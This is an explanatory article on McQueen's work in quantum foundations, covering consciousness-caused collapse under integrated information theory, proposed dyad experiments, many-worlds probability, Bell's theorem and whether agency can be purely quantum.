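In 2016 McQueen and Chalmers were considering two triggers from IIT, Φ and the structure that represents which experience a system has. By 2021 they had rejected Φ. They imagine someone in a dark room looking at a screen that is in a superposition of blue and green. If seeing blue and seeing green involve the same Φ, then Φ is not superposed, so there is no collapse and the person stays in a superposition of two different experiences. Collapse must therefore depend on which experience the person has. They represent each experience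 by a "Q-shape" ("qualia shape").

The feedback dyad, IIT's pair of elements that swap states at each step, shows how a Q-shape works. Suppose that we know the present state of only one element. Two next states are then possible, each with a probability of one half:

| Present state (A, B) | Next state, knowing only A | Next state, knowing only B |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | (0,0) or (1,0) | (0,0) or (0,1) |
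| (0,1) | (0,0) or (1,0) | (1,0) or (1,1) |
| (1,0) | (0,1) or (1,1) | (0,0) or (0,1) |
| (1,1) | (0,1) or (1,1) | (1,0) or (1,1) |

The probabilities for the previous state are the same. Each row of the table, together with its counterpart for the past, is the dyad's Q-shape in that state. In general each part also has a weight, but here the weights are equal. All four states have the same Φ, but their Q-shapes differ.

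The physicist Adrian Kent doubts that Φ is ruled out. In *Collapse and Measures of Consciousness*, Kent (2020) points out that blue and green excite different cells and evoke different memories, so they will hardly ever produce exactly the same Φ. A tiny difference might be enough for a quick collapse. Similarly, in some theories where gravity causes collapse, superpositions collapse even when the gravitational fields of their components differ by far too little to measure. One could try to equalize the two values of Φ by brightening the green screen, but nobody knows how bright it would have to be, and the values would soon differ again.

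An artificial network might have exactly the same Φ in two different states. Kent argues that if the two states are perfect mirror images, a theory like IIT should assign them the same experience, so no superposition of experiences arises. Networks can also have equal Φ in states that are not mirror images, and he suggests that a network in a lasting superposition of such states might have no experience at all. We could not rule this out from our own experience, because our brains would never stay in such a superposition.

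Elias Okon and Miguel Ángel Sebastián had defended a Φ theory on other grounds. They appealed to decoherence, in which contact with an environment makes a quantum system behave as if it were in one of a fixed set of states. They argued that the measuring device disturbs its surroundings, which then affect the observer, so the alternatives will almost never have equal Φ. Chalmers and McQueen reply that this argument doesn't apply to an observer who sees only the screen, and that only the Q-shape theory gives every aspect of experience a causal role. In their 2026 paper, McQueen and colleagues grant that one might doubt whether human experiences ever match exactly in Φ, but note that IIT allows exact matches in AI, especially on neuromorphic hardware.

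Kent seems to have the stronger argument about people. The blue and green screens do not show that a Φ theory is fatally flawed unless someone calculates how fast the collapse would happen. The argument from causal role survives his criticism, but it will persuade only those who already want consciousness to have a causal role.

### What is left in the tails

McQueen's 2015 paper *Four Tails Problems for Dynamical Collapse Theories* is about the tails, the tiny amplitudes that the losing alternatives keep after a collapse. He considers it a pseudo-problem that a particle with a tail is not strictly in any one place. He worries instead that the tails have structure. If the main part of the wave function contains a pointer on the left and a person reading it, the tail contains a pointer on the right and a person reading that. Shrinking the tail's amplitude does not change how its parts are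 related, so it is hard to see why only one result has occurred. The tiny amplitude does correspond to a tiny probability, but in a collapse theory that is the probability of a future collapse, and it does not settle what exists now.

McQueen then restates the problem to account for the physical effects of collapses on the tails. He argues that trying to solve it by replacing the bell curve with a function of another shape creates a new conflict with relativity.

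In the 2013 draft, Chalmers and McQueen could say that their special property had no tails, because it was never superposed. They could no longer say this once they allowed it to be superposed. In the gambling game one player is eventually ruined, but in the continuous equation the loser's share keeps shrinking and never reaches zero. When someone sees blue, a faint remnant of seeing green remains, and it has all the structure that IIT requires for an experience. The 2021 chapter sets the tails aside, along with the conflict between collapse and relativity, as difficulties for every collapse theory. That is fair when comparing the theory with CSL, but the tails are arguably a worse problem for this theory, since it was meant to explain why we have one definite experience.

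### A test on a quantum computer

Unlike many interpretations of quantum mechanics, this one makes predictions of its own. If a property resists superposition, experimenters should have trouble finding interference between its different values. By 2019, researchers had observed interference in molecules of about 2,000 atoms, so whatever causes collapse is probably not present in anything that simple.

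IIT makes the test much easier because it counts even a dyad as conscious. The test is to put the dyad into a superposition of (1,0) and (0,0) and look for interference. Ordinary quantum mechanics predicts that an isolated dyad will show interference, whereas it will show none if Q-shapes collapse quickly. McQueen and colleagues call this system "Schrödinger's dyad" and propose preparing it by setting A to 0, feeding an equal superposition of 0 and 1 into B, and letting the two swap states.

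Aaronson had suggested using a Fredkin gate, which swaps two bits only if a third bit is on. Other researchers had already built a quantum version and put it into a superposition. Chalmers and McQueen do not count this as a refutation, because signals in the gate travel only forwards and its Φ is probably zero. A proper test needs quantum feedback. They describe one possible design, in which pulses of light swap the states of two trapped ions.

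The 2026 paper contains an even simpler design, with two photons in a pair of crossed optical cables whose ends feed back to their beginnings. Whether this is a dyad depends on what counts as its parts. If the parts are the photons, each keeps its own polarisation (the direction in which its light vibrates), and the pair has no Φ. If the parts are two locations in the cables, the locations swap states and the pair is conscious. McQueen and colleagues choose the second description because it gives more Φ, extending a principle from IIT 4.0. It is odd for the consciousness of two cables to depend on this choice. Physicists also routinely keep photons in superpositions of polarisation, so few would expect these to collapse.

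Chalmers and McQueen do not expect the simplest version of their theory to survive. They write that it would be "foolhardy" to bet against larger and larger quantum superpositions. If a dyad shows interference, one could require a higher Φ for consciousness, slow down the collapse, or replace IIT with another theory. So no single experiment would refute the general idea, though each would rule out a specific combination of theories. Much later tests might use a simulated brain on a quantum computer, or even an isolated human.

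They say there is "a research program here worth exploring", but that they do not endorse the theory. Both have considerable sympathy with the rival many-worlds interpretation. They claim to have provided an "existence proof" that a theory of collapse by consciousness can be reasonably precise.

### How many operators does it take?

McQueen's project with Müller led to an April 2026 paper in the journal *Entropy* that limits this claim. McQueen and colleagues start from the requirement that very different experiences should collapse quickly and similar ones slowly, then ask how complicated the equation must be to meet it.

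The dyad is enough to show the difficulty. Two of its states are neighbours if they differ in one element, and opposites if they differ in both. In the table of Q-shapes, neighbours differ in one column and opposites in two. So the distance between the experiences is some number *a* for neighbours and a larger number *b* for opposites.

A single collapse operator cannot produce the right collapse rates. It gives each of the four states an eigenvalue, and the rates depend only on the gaps between eigenvalues, so we can set the smallest to zero. Suppose (0,0) has the smallest eigenvalue. Its neighbours, (0,1) and (1,0), are both at distance *a* from it, so their eigenvalues must be equally far from zero. Neither can be negative, so they must be equal. But (0,1) and (1,0) are opposites, at distance *b* from each other, so their eigenvalues must differ. The same contradiction arises whichever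 state has the smallest eigenvalue.

One can still choose eigenvalues that make every superposition collapse at least as fast as it should, but some will then collapse too fast. McQueen and colleagues try the eigenvalues 2, 0, 4 and 6 for (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). The neighbours (0,0) and (0,1) then have a gap of 2, while the neighbours (0,1) and (1,1) have a gap of 6. Since the collapse rate is proportional to the square of the gap, the second pair collapses nine times as fast as the first, although the experiences in one pair are as similar as those in the other.

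The remedy is to use several collapse operators and add up their effects. The dyad's four Q-shapes form a flat square, so two operators are enough, one whose eigenvalue is the state of A and one whose eigenvalue is the state of B. McQueen and colleagues say the shapes form a tetrahedron, which would call for three. With two operators, neighbours differ by 1 in one operator and opposites differ by 1 in both, so opposites collapse exactly twice as fast as neighbours. This correction does not affect the proof about a single operator, which amounts to showing that the corners of a square cannot be placed along a line with their distances kept in order.

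A general law cannot be tailored to the dyad, however. It needs an operator for every independent component of a Q-shape. A system of *n* elements with *d* possible states each has 2ⁿ − 1 subsystems, counting the whole. Each has two probability distributions over *d*ⁿ states, one for the past and one for the future, and one weight. The number of operators is therefore:

(2ⁿ − 1)(2*d*ⁿ + 1)

This gives 27 for the dyad and 385 for three elements with three states each. Ten on-off elements would need more than two million. If the dyad's elements are quantum bits, it needs 99.

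The original theory already had many operators, so the proof does not refute it. The formula in the 2021 chapter gives 96 for a quantum dyad, which differs from the later count because it does not count the three weights separately. The later paper adds an argument that the complexity is unavoidable. A large number of operators is not a serious problem in itself, since CSL has one for every point in space. But the operators in CSL depend only on where matter actually is, whereas a Q-shape depends on what the system would do in states it is not in. A fundamental law that depends on such facts would be very unusual.

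The conclusion still holds under the newer IIT 4.0, though the example changes. IIT 4.0 assigns all four states of the dyad the same experience, so Schrödinger's dyad is no longer in a superposition of experiences, and finding interference in it would not test this version of the theory. The change also removes Chalmers and McQueen's simplest example of different experiences with equal Φ, which helps Kent. But IIT 4.0 describes an experience partly by the relations among its components. One system of three elements has 60 such relations, and one of five has more than 13,000. A law that responded to each relation separately would need at least one operator per relation.

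McQueen and colleagues leave open whether consciousness collapses the wave function, but they think the same difficulty will face any theory on which experience depends on a system's organisation as well as its momentary state. The difficulty also makes the theory harder to test. To distinguish collapse by consciousness from ordinary decoherence, experimenters would need to know how fast each superposition should collapse, and this may be infeasible to calculate for any system much larger than a dyad. Collapse rates might instead match experiences only roughly, as they do with a single operator. In that case, experimenters could not rely on superpositions of more different experiences collapsing faster.

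## What has he argued about many worlds, Bell's theorem and purely quantum agents?

Much of McQueen's work on quantum mechanics is not about consciousness. The interpretation he has most openly favoured is many worlds, in which the wave function never collapses and a different copy of the observer sees each possible result. McQueen and Vaidman (2018) call it "the best interpretation" in *In defence of the self-location uncertainty account of probability*.

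### Which world am I in?

If every possible result of an experiment occurs, as many worlds implies, it is hard to see what a 36% chance of one of them could mean. McQueen and Vaidman answer with a thought experiment that Vaidman devised in 1998. An experimenter takes a sleeping pill before seeing the result, and assistants carry her to room A or room B depending on what it was. The rooms look identical. When her two successors wake up, each could know the wave function of the whole universe and still not know which room she is in. On McQueen and Vaidman's account, probability measures this uncertainty about one's own location.

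McQueen and Vaidman postulate that the probability of being in a given world is the square of its amplitude, and derive this from two principles. The first is symmetry, which they apply to a particle in an equal superposition of three distant places, each with a detector and a sleeping person. Each sleeper is moved to a new room if the detector at their location finds the particle. The three sleepers are in equivalent situations, so each should assign a probability of 1/3 to waking in the new room.

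The second principle is that what happens in a region depends only on the quantum state of that region and its immediate surroundings. Suppose someone merges the second and third parts of the wave function at a fourth place. Nothing has changed for the first sleeper, whose probability is still 1/3, so the probability for the fourth place is 2/3. These probabilities match the squared amplitudes, whereas counting worlds would give 1/2 each, since there are now only two.

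Sebens and Carroll's *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2014) offers a rival derivation, in which observers are uncertain which world they are in as soon as the worlds split. McQueen and Vaidman reject it, arguing that an observer whom the result has not yet affected is one person present in both worlds and so has no location to be uncertain about.

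The philosopher David Albert objects that the uncertainty comes too late, because people need probabilities before an experiment, when they are deciding how to bet. McQueen and Vaidman concede that nobody is uncertain beforehand, but reply that the experimenter should bet as her successors would want, since those successors will collect the winnings. In *Probability of self-location in the framework of the many-worlds interpretation*, Vaidman (2025) argues that an operational definition of "self" answers Albert's worries.

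McQueen's colleague Emily Adlam raises a deeper objection in *Against Self-Location* (2024), where she denies that rationality fixes any such probabilities. If a coin toss decides which room you sleep in, you can base your confidence about where you are on how coins behave. But if copies of you wake in both rooms, you have nothing to base it on, because no process has put *you* in one of them. McQueen and Vaidman say that giving every world equal probability would be like giving every American state equal probability after being dropped blindfolded at a random point in America. The comparison seems to help Adlam, because a random process determines where the traveller lands, and many worlds contains no such process.

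### Three assumptions behind Bell's theorem

Physicists often take Bell's theorem to prove that distant events influence each other instantly. Waegell and McQueen (2020), in *Reformulating Bell's Theorem*, restate it as a choice between three assumptions, at least one of which must be false:

- **Local causality:** no event affects another that is too far away for light to reach in time.
- **No superdeterminism:** the properties that fix how a system will respond to a measurement do not also fix which measurement people will make.
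- **One world:** every measurement has a single definite result.

They then use the first two assumptions and the results of experiments to prove that there are many worlds, without relying on a wave function. Three specially prepared particles go to Alice, Bob and Charlie, who are far apart. Each measures their particle's spin in one of two directions, X or Y, and gets +1 or −1. If all three measure X, their results always multiply to −1. If one measures X and the other two measure Y, the results multiply to +1.

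Suppose all three measure X, and Alice and Bob get +1 while Charlie gets −1. If Alice and Bob had measured Y instead, Charlie would still have got −1, because their choices cannot affect him. Their results must then have opposite signs, say +1 for Alice and −1 for Bob. If Alice and Charlie had measured Y while Bob measured X, Alice would still have got +1 for Y and Bob +1 for X, so Charlie must get +1 for Y. If Bob and Charlie had measured Y while Alice measured X, Bob would have got −1 and Charlie +1, so Alice must get −1. But she got +1 for the same measurement at the start. Waegell and McQueen conclude that there must be two Alices, one for each result.

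One could avoid this conclusion by accepting superdeterminism, in which the particles' properties are correlated in advance with the experimenters' choices. Waegell and McQueen regard this as conspiratorial, like a correlation between two ordinary coin flips. McQueen returned to this option in a 2025 paper, *From statistical dependence to the space of possible superdeterministic theories*. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, giving up the independence of choices and properties is a possible way to keep local causality.

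### Is many worlds local?

Most supporters of many worlds think that it keeps local causality too. Brown and Timpson (2015), in *Bell on Bell's theorem*, call this "a commonplace". Suppose Alice and Bob each have one of two entangled particles, whose spins always come out opposite. Entangled particles share a joint state that their separate states do not determine. In a collapse theory, Alice's measurement of her particle instantly changes the state of Bob's, whereas in many worlds it leaves the state of Bob's particle, taken by itself, unchanged.

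Waegell and McQueen (2025), in *Nonlocal action in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, reply that Alice's measurement still changes the joint state. They count this as action at a distance, because the joint state explains why the Alice who saw "up" will later meet only the Bob who saw "down". Their opponents say that Alice has merely changed a relation, just as Socrates' death instantly made his wife Xanthippe a widow, however far away she was, without anything travelling faster than light. Waegell and McQueen answer that many worlds needs the joint state to explain what we observe, whereas no physical theory needs widowhood for that.

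Norsen (2026), in *Snakes on a Hyper-Plane*, adds that Xanthippe became a widow only because Socrates himself changed, whereas Alice's measurement changes the joint state of the two particles but not the separate state of either. Norsen finds it most natural to count this as a violation of locality but does not insist, since the usual definitions of locality assume that everything real has a definite place.

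Supporters can still reply, with good reason, that the joint state already paired "up" with "down" before Alice did anything. That pairing arose locally, when the particles were together, and Alice's measurement only adds her to it. Much of the dispute is therefore about what "local" should mean. Waegell and McQueen accept that no measurement on Bob's side could reveal the change.

But it does affect McQueen's earlier work. In 2020 he and Waegell asked why Sebens and Carroll's observers should consider only their own surroundings if the theory is not fully local. One could ask McQueen and Vaidman the same question. Waegell and McQueen suggest that McQueen and Vaidman's proof could rely on the ban on faster-than-light signals instead.

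They also describe a version of many worlds that is fully local. It replaces the single wave function of the universe with a separate one at each point in space and time. Each one includes only what could have reached that point. Nobody yet knows the theory's general equations, and it assumes the Born rule instead of deriving it. Waegell and McQueen say they are not advocating any interpretation. In a 2020 chapter, McQueen argues that common sense favours many worlds. Many worlds seems to be the only interpretation he has plainly endorsed, though his later papers compare interpretations more than they defend one.

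### What an agent has to do

Whatever the right interpretation is, people manage to gather information and decide what to do. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, argue that a purely quantum system, one that evolves without decoherence or collapse, could not. They require an agent to do three things:

1. build a model of the world around it;
2. use the model to work out the likely consequences of different actions;
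3. reliably take the action with the highest expected utility, the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

For example, suppose there is an 80% chance of rain and you are thinking of walking to work. If exercise is worth +5 to you and getting wet −10, walking is worth −5 in the rain and +5 otherwise. That averages to −3. The bus is the better choice if its expected utility is higher.

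Physicists often use "agent" much more loosely. FQxI's *The Quantum Agent* counts even a logic gate as an agent. Adlam and colleagues accept that there are other notions of agency, but they focus on the kind people show when they deliberate, because quantum theories of mind and free will are meant to explain that kind.

### Why copying fails

The first two conditions conflict with the no-cloning theorem, which says that no quantum operation can perfectly copy an arbitrary unknown state. Suppose a machine turns 0 into 00 and 1 into 11, and its input is a superposition with amplitudes 0.6 for 0 and 0.8 for 1. Quantum evolution is linear, so the machine acts on each part separately and produces amplitudes of 0.6 for 00 and 0.8 for 11. Two true copies would have amplitudes of 0.36 for 00, 0.48 for 01, 0.48 for 10 and 0.64 for 11. The machine has instead made an entangled pair whose members always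 match.

A quantum state can be copied if one knows a basis to which it belongs, meaning a set of mutually exclusive alternatives such as 0 and 1. In everyday life, decoherence supplies a preferred basis, usually one of fairly definite positions. According to Adlam and colleagues, a purely quantum agent in a purely quantum environment has no preferred basis, so the states it encounters are unknown to it.

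A purely quantum agent cannot copy a state from its environment into a model. It could move the state into the model, but the model would then describe something no longer there. It also cannot copy the model to try out two actions. Trying both in superposition on a single copy doesn't help, because the agent cannot tell from the result which outcome came from which action.

Approximate copying is possible but poor. The best method that works equally well for every state makes two copies with a fidelity of 5/6, where fidelity is the probability that a copy would pass a test for being the original. For *M* copies, the fidelity is (2*M* + 1)/(3*M*), which is 0.7 for ten copies and falls towards 2/3. A state chosen at random would have a fidelity of 1/2 on average. An agent's models therefore get worse as it compares more actions.

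### Choosing the best action

Adlam and colleagues next suppose that the environment contains unlimited copies of the same state, and argue that the agent still fails the third condition. The agent's goal is to put a quantum bit into the state 0, and it can either leave the bit alone or flip it. It leaves one copy alone, flips a second, and uses the two results to control what happens to a third. If every copy is definitely 0 or definitely 1, the third always ends up in the state 0.

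Now suppose each copy has a probability of 3/4 of being 0. The first digit below is the result of leaving a copy alone, and the second is the result of flipping one:

| Trial results | Squared amplitude | Action on the third copy | Chance that it is then 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | 9/16 | leave alone | 3/4 |
| 10 | 1/16 | flip | 1/4 |
| 00 | 3/16 | both, in superposition | 1/2 |
| 11 | 3/16 | both, in superposition | 1/2 |

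Multiplying across each row and adding the products gives a fidelity of 0.625 with the target. Leaving the third copy alone would have given 0.75, so the agent would have done better not to deliberate. Adlam and colleagues attribute this to linearity. A circuit that responds correctly to 01 and to 10 must respond to a superposition of them with a superposition of the two actions, when it should take only the better one.

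The proof is correct for this kind of circuit, but the example does not show that quantum deliberation is worse than the ordinary kind. Someone who measured the two trial copies and followed the same rule would also score 0.625. The score is low because one trial of each action is too small a sample. With unlimited copies, a circuit could leave 101 of them alone and then, without measurement or collapse, act on the target according to whether most are 0. In the example, the majority would be wrong with probability below one in a million, so the fidelity would be almost exactly 0.75.

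No circuit can choose perfectly for every state, but Adlam and colleagues require only that an agent choose reliably. They could reply that such a large register is starting to behave classically, which would be a different argument from the one about linearity.

They also tested four circuits on 26 states spread evenly over the possible states of a quantum bit. These are the fidelities when the circuits had perfect copies:

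| Actions tried | Copies used | Worst | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flip only | 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| leave alone, flip | 3 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| leave alone, flip, one other rotation | 4 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| leave alone, three other rotations | 5 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

A state taken at random from the environment would average 1/2, and an agent that always made the right choice between leaving and flipping would average only about 0.74 on these states, so 0.67 is better than it looks. The first circuit does as well as the second, but Adlam and colleagues do not count it as deliberating because it tries only one action. Approximate copies gave almost the same averages because the circuits used the entanglement between the copies. Adlam and colleagues say this is not deliberation either, since the agent no longer has separate models to compare. They leave open whether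 better circuits exist.

### Does deliberation need copies?

The case against quantum agents therefore depends mainly on the requirement for copies. An agent could avoid copying by storing the right action for every situation in a table. Adlam and colleagues answer that in a complex environment the table would be impossibly large and of little help in new situations. They cite a proof by Jonathan Richens and colleagues that any system able to pursue long-term goals in a complex environment must have an accurate predictive model of it. That proof supports the first condition, but it doesn't show that an agent needs several copies of its model.

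A more promising alternative is to use one model repeatedly. Quantum operations are reversible, so an agent could simulate one action, undo the simulation and try the next. Adlam and colleagues point out that undoing the simulation also erases its result. The agent could record the result first, but this works cleanly only if the result is definite in a known basis. If the result is an unknown superposition, recording it entangles the record with the model, and the agent can no longer fully undo the simulation. So the premise can survive in a weaker form. Deliberation requires a lasting record of how each action turned out, even if it doesn't require copies of the whole model.

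It is less clear that the obstacle depends on what the *agent* is made of. Adlam and colleagues accept that a classical agent can't copy unknown quantum states either. A quantum agent that knows the basis of everything it meets can satisfy all three conditions without any decoherence inside it, but they call this the "classical limit" and do not count it as purely quantum. Their argument shows that agents need a preferred basis, and the stronger claim in the title depends on treating a preferred basis as a classical feature. The paper does not seem to have received a published reply yet.

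### Many worlds and quantum computers

The need for a preferred basis explains why there can be agents in many worlds even though the wave function never collapses. Decoherence divides the wave function into worlds in which large objects have fairly definite positions. People can copy information about those positions, so they can build models and compare plans. The result applies only to systems small or isolated enough to escape decoherence.

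Quantum computers are an intermediate case. They work in a basis of 0s and 1s, but people and classical equipment prepare the inputs in that basis and read the outputs. A quantum computer could simulate an agent with this help, but Adlam and colleagues argue that it would do badly if it had to draw its inputs directly from a quantum environment with no preferred basis. An AI program could still run on a quantum computer, since its data would start out classical.

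### Orch OR

Adlam and colleagues also apply their result to quantum theories of consciousness. Giacomo Mauro D'Ariano and Federico Faggin, for instance, propose that experiences are private because each is a quantum state that nobody can copy. If so, it is hard to see how anyone could remember an experience or use it to make a decision. D'Ariano and Faggin suggest that the brain prepares the same state many times and measures the copies, but the no-cloning theorem forbids this if the state is unknown.

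The best-known theory of this kind is orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), by the physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff. It locates consciousness in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons. The proteins enter superpositions that spread across many neurons and carry out a quantum computation. When a superposition reaches a threshold set by gravity, it collapses in a way no computer could simulate, and each collapse is a moment of experience.

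Adlam and colleagues ask whether the quantum system in the microtubules has information about the basis in which it receives input from the rest of the brain. If it doesn't, it cannot copy the input and so cannot deliberate. If it does, it may simply do what a classical system would, so the quantum computation seems redundant. Or it may make real use of superposition, and then Penrose and Hameroff must explain how a small coherent system stores information about a classical basis.

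That last option might work. Quantum computers use superposition to process classical inputs, with classical equipment fixing the basis, and the rest of the brain might play the same role for microtubules. Penrose and Hameroff could also say that deliberation is classical and only consciousness is quantum. They would then have to explain how experience influences decisions, because Adlam and colleagues say that different experiences could leave the microtubules in the same state. Orch OR has no explicit account of deliberation, so the dilemma shows what such an account would need but does not refute the theory.

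McQueen had earlier defended Orch OR against a claim that underground measurements of radiation had refuted it. In a comment for *Physics of Life Reviews*, he agreed that the measurements ruled out one variant of the theory. But he argued that nobody had ever advocated that variant and that it contradicted what Penrose and Hameroff believed.
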